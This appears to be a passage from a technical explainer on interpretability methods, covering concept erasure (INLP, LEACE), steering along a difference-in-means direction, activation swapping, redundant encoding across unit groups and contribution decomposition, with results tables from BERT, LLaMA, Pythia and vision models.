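In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. Removing one probe's direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often decode the property from what remains. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats both steps until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the most common label.

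Removing any directions can lower word-prediction accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. INLP might also remove properties that correlate with the target. To test for this, they supplied the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of label information is enough to explain the drop.

The table shows word-prediction accuracy in per cent. Without any removal it was 94%.

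| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Property removed | Random removal | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

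Probes found phrase boundaries in BERT's activations far more accurately than the roughly 59% expected from guessing, but removing the boundary information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably uses that information or something closely tied to it. Elazar and colleagues conclude the same about grammatical relations, but the evidence is weak because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing information about those relations.

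The test that found no effect from removing phrase boundaries let BERT see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends, slightly more than with random removal. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in layers before the edit. A finding of no effect therefore applies only to the layers after the edit and the behaviour measured.

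### Erasing with the smallest change

INLP needs many rounds partly because it removes the directions that classify best, which usually differ from the difference in means, δ. For the two units with a correlation of 0.8 and δ = (1, 0), the best weights are (1, −0.8). After that direction is removed, the class means still differ by (0.39, 0.49), which another probe can detect.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (*LEACE*, 2023) replace the repeated rounds with an exact formula. They prove for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the theorem mentioned earlier that no linear predictor can beat a constant when all classes have the same mean. Replacing each activation with its class mean can't raise a linear predictor's average loss, and when the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every class. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can beat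 a constant.

Many edits make the means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear edit, plus a constant, that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of all activations, *W* whitens them, *P* projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ for all the activations together, this becomes

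$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The weights *w* point in the same direction as LDA's, so LEACE decodes the property using a joint decoder and subtracts it along the difference in means.

In the two-unit example, projecting out δ sets the first unit to the same value for every sentence, which also removes its variation with sentence length. LEACE sets the first unit to its best linear prediction from the second, so it still varies with length. Both methods make the class means equal, but with classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for the projection.

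The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing this information, while LEACE removed 17. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, and LEACE did so at layer 11.

They also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. Each edit changes the activations in later layers, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on activations already changed by the earlier edits. The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, and its last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) also makes the class means equal but does not account for correlations among units.

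| Model | Unedited | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

If we had used only SAL, we would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. Even LEACE left Pythia 12B worse than the predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't do that much damage by itself, so some of the damage presumably comes from giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

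LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover non-linear decoders. In the earlier example where two classes differed only in the correlation between units (+0.8 or −0.8), the class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a product of the units still decodes the class. The network's own non-linear layers could use that information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover AUROC either. If every positive example scores 1, while 90% of negatives score 0 and the rest score 10, both classes have a mean score of 1, but the AUROC is 0.9.

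Erasing one property can also disturb another that correlates with it, such as profession when we erase gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, and the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between its rates of correctly identifying women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, possibly because LEACE equalises the mean embeddings of men and women overall but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the activations' covariance with a second label, such as profession.

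### Adding a direction

If we add a multiple of a direction to an activation and the output changes as expected, later layers respond to that direction, but it may not represent the concept we had in mind. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It was unreliable as a truth probe, and worse than chance on some datasets. Yet shifting Llama-2-13B's activations along the difference in means between the two kinds of text changed its answers about Spanish words, with effects of 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false, where 1 is complete success. In the statements about Spanish words, truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95, which may explain why the shift worked.

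The direction that classifies best often steers poorly because some of its weights only cancel noise. EleutherAI has a more general argument for using the difference in means, δ, instead. Suppose later layers read a concept with unknown weights β. Our labels may not match the network's concept exactly, so we assume only that β·*x* plus some constant predicts our labels better than a constant alone. Then β·δ must be positive, because a readout whose average is no higher for positive examples than for negative ones can't predict better than a constant. Conversely, any β for which β·δ is positive gives a readout that predicts better than a constant once it is rescaled and shifted appropriately.

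Adding a vector *u* of length 1 to an activation changes the readout by β·*u*. If *u* points along the difference in means δ, the change is positive for every β that meets the assumption. If *u* points in any other direction, values of β that meet the assumption can make the change arbitrarily negative. The difference in means is therefore the best direction in the worst case.

For example, let δ = (1, 0) and suppose the network computes its readout of the concept with weights β = (1, 2). A shift of length 1 along δ raises the readout by 1. A shift of the same length along the LDA weights, (0.78, −0.62), moves the readout in the wrong direction, lowering it by 0.47, even though LDA is the better classifier.

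The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, since β·δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also assumes a linear readout, whereas the layers that follow are non-linear. If we knew β, steering along β itself would be better.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Erasing and adding can produce activations that no real input would cause. Swapping instead uses activations from real inputs. Marks and Tegmark asked Llama-2-13B whether it is true that Chicago is in Canada. They recorded the activations for the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They then ran the Chicago prompt, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the model's answer moved from false towards true.

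Marks and Tegmark repeated this for every token and layer and found that a swap had a large effect in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. But a swap transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. At the city's name it probably transfers the city, and at the end of the prompt it transfers the model's answer. They suspected that the activations at the end of the statement represented its truth, so they trained their probes there.

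A successful swap therefore shows where the network holds information it uses, but not which property matters. We can test the decoded property more directly by swapping only the part of the activation along one direction, although the resulting mixture may again be unlike any real activation.

### The same information in separate groups of units

Removing information from some units may have no effect because other units hold the same information. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, divided layers into four non-overlapping groups of units and tested whether each group responded to the same change in the input. Shu blended a faint texture into the background of 1,024 bird photographs, leaving the birds unchanged, and subtracted the average response to that texture. Each group's remaining response resembled that of the other three groups much more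 for the same photograph than for a different one. The cosine similarity was higher by 0.56–0.60 in a layer of ResNet-18 and by 0.87–0.88 in a vision transformer. These comparisons used only 16 dimensions, which contained 42% and 49% of the response's squared size, respectively.

Shu also tested two small language models on whether two people in a prompt had the same attribute. A direction fitted with one type of query perfectly separated matching from non-matching cases with the other type. This held in every group of units in both models, for 256 new pairs of names, although each comparison involved only four cases with the same two names.

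The network can still use this shared information differently from task to task. For a small edit, the change in the output is approximately

$$\tau = \sum_k g_k\,\Delta h_k$$

where $\Delta h_k$ is the change in unit *k* and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. The terms can be positive or negative, so large contributions can cancel. A different task has different gradients, which can reverse the sign of a group's contribution.

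To test this, Shu selected two groups of 384 feed-forward units in a vision transformer. On the images used for selection, group A counteracted the background's effect when the network was distinguishing coots from bramblings, and group B did so for black swans and ruffed grouse. Shu then weakened each group's response to the background edit by 10% on 264 new photographs. The table shows how much this changed the size of the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (the raw score the network gives a class).

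| Weakened group | Coot or brambling | Swan or grouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | +19.3 | −10.9 |
| B | −7.6 | +40.5 |

Weakening group A made the background matter more for one comparison and less for the other, and weakening group B did the opposite. Both comparisons came from the same run of the network, so only the choice of output differed. However, the effects are tiny, and only 97 of the 264 photographs individually showed group A's pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the prompt also reversed the average effect of an identical edit, from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits, but the effect did not reverse in Llama-3.2-1B with the same answer words. Shu is an independent researcher working with small models, and the results need replication.

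If the pattern holds more widely, a removal test on one task can't rule out that the network uses the information for another. Shu also cites earlier evidence that later layers can compensate for a missing signal, so a removal test can miss information the network normally uses.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Another approach is to look for structure in units' contributions to the output, instead of decoding their activations first and testing their effect later. A unit's contribution is roughly its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In the opening example, the unit that records sentence length always contributes zero, no matter how well a probe can decode length from it.

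Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much channels in ResNet-50 contributed to the top class's logit for 50,000 images. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over several steps so that the contributions sum to the output, and summed the contributions over image positions to get one number per channel. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these numbers. Each direction in its dictionary, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to drive the output together.

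Contribution modes matched image classes better than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues then removed the channels with the largest weights in the modes that best matched a class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but little else. Across the 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did.

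Some of this advantage is expected, because contributions estimate each channel's effect on the output, which the test measures. In a vision transformer, contribution modes again did better than activation modes, but removing channels worked less well than in ResNet-50. The modes include only positive contributions, so this analysis would miss groups like Shu's that counteract an effect on the output.
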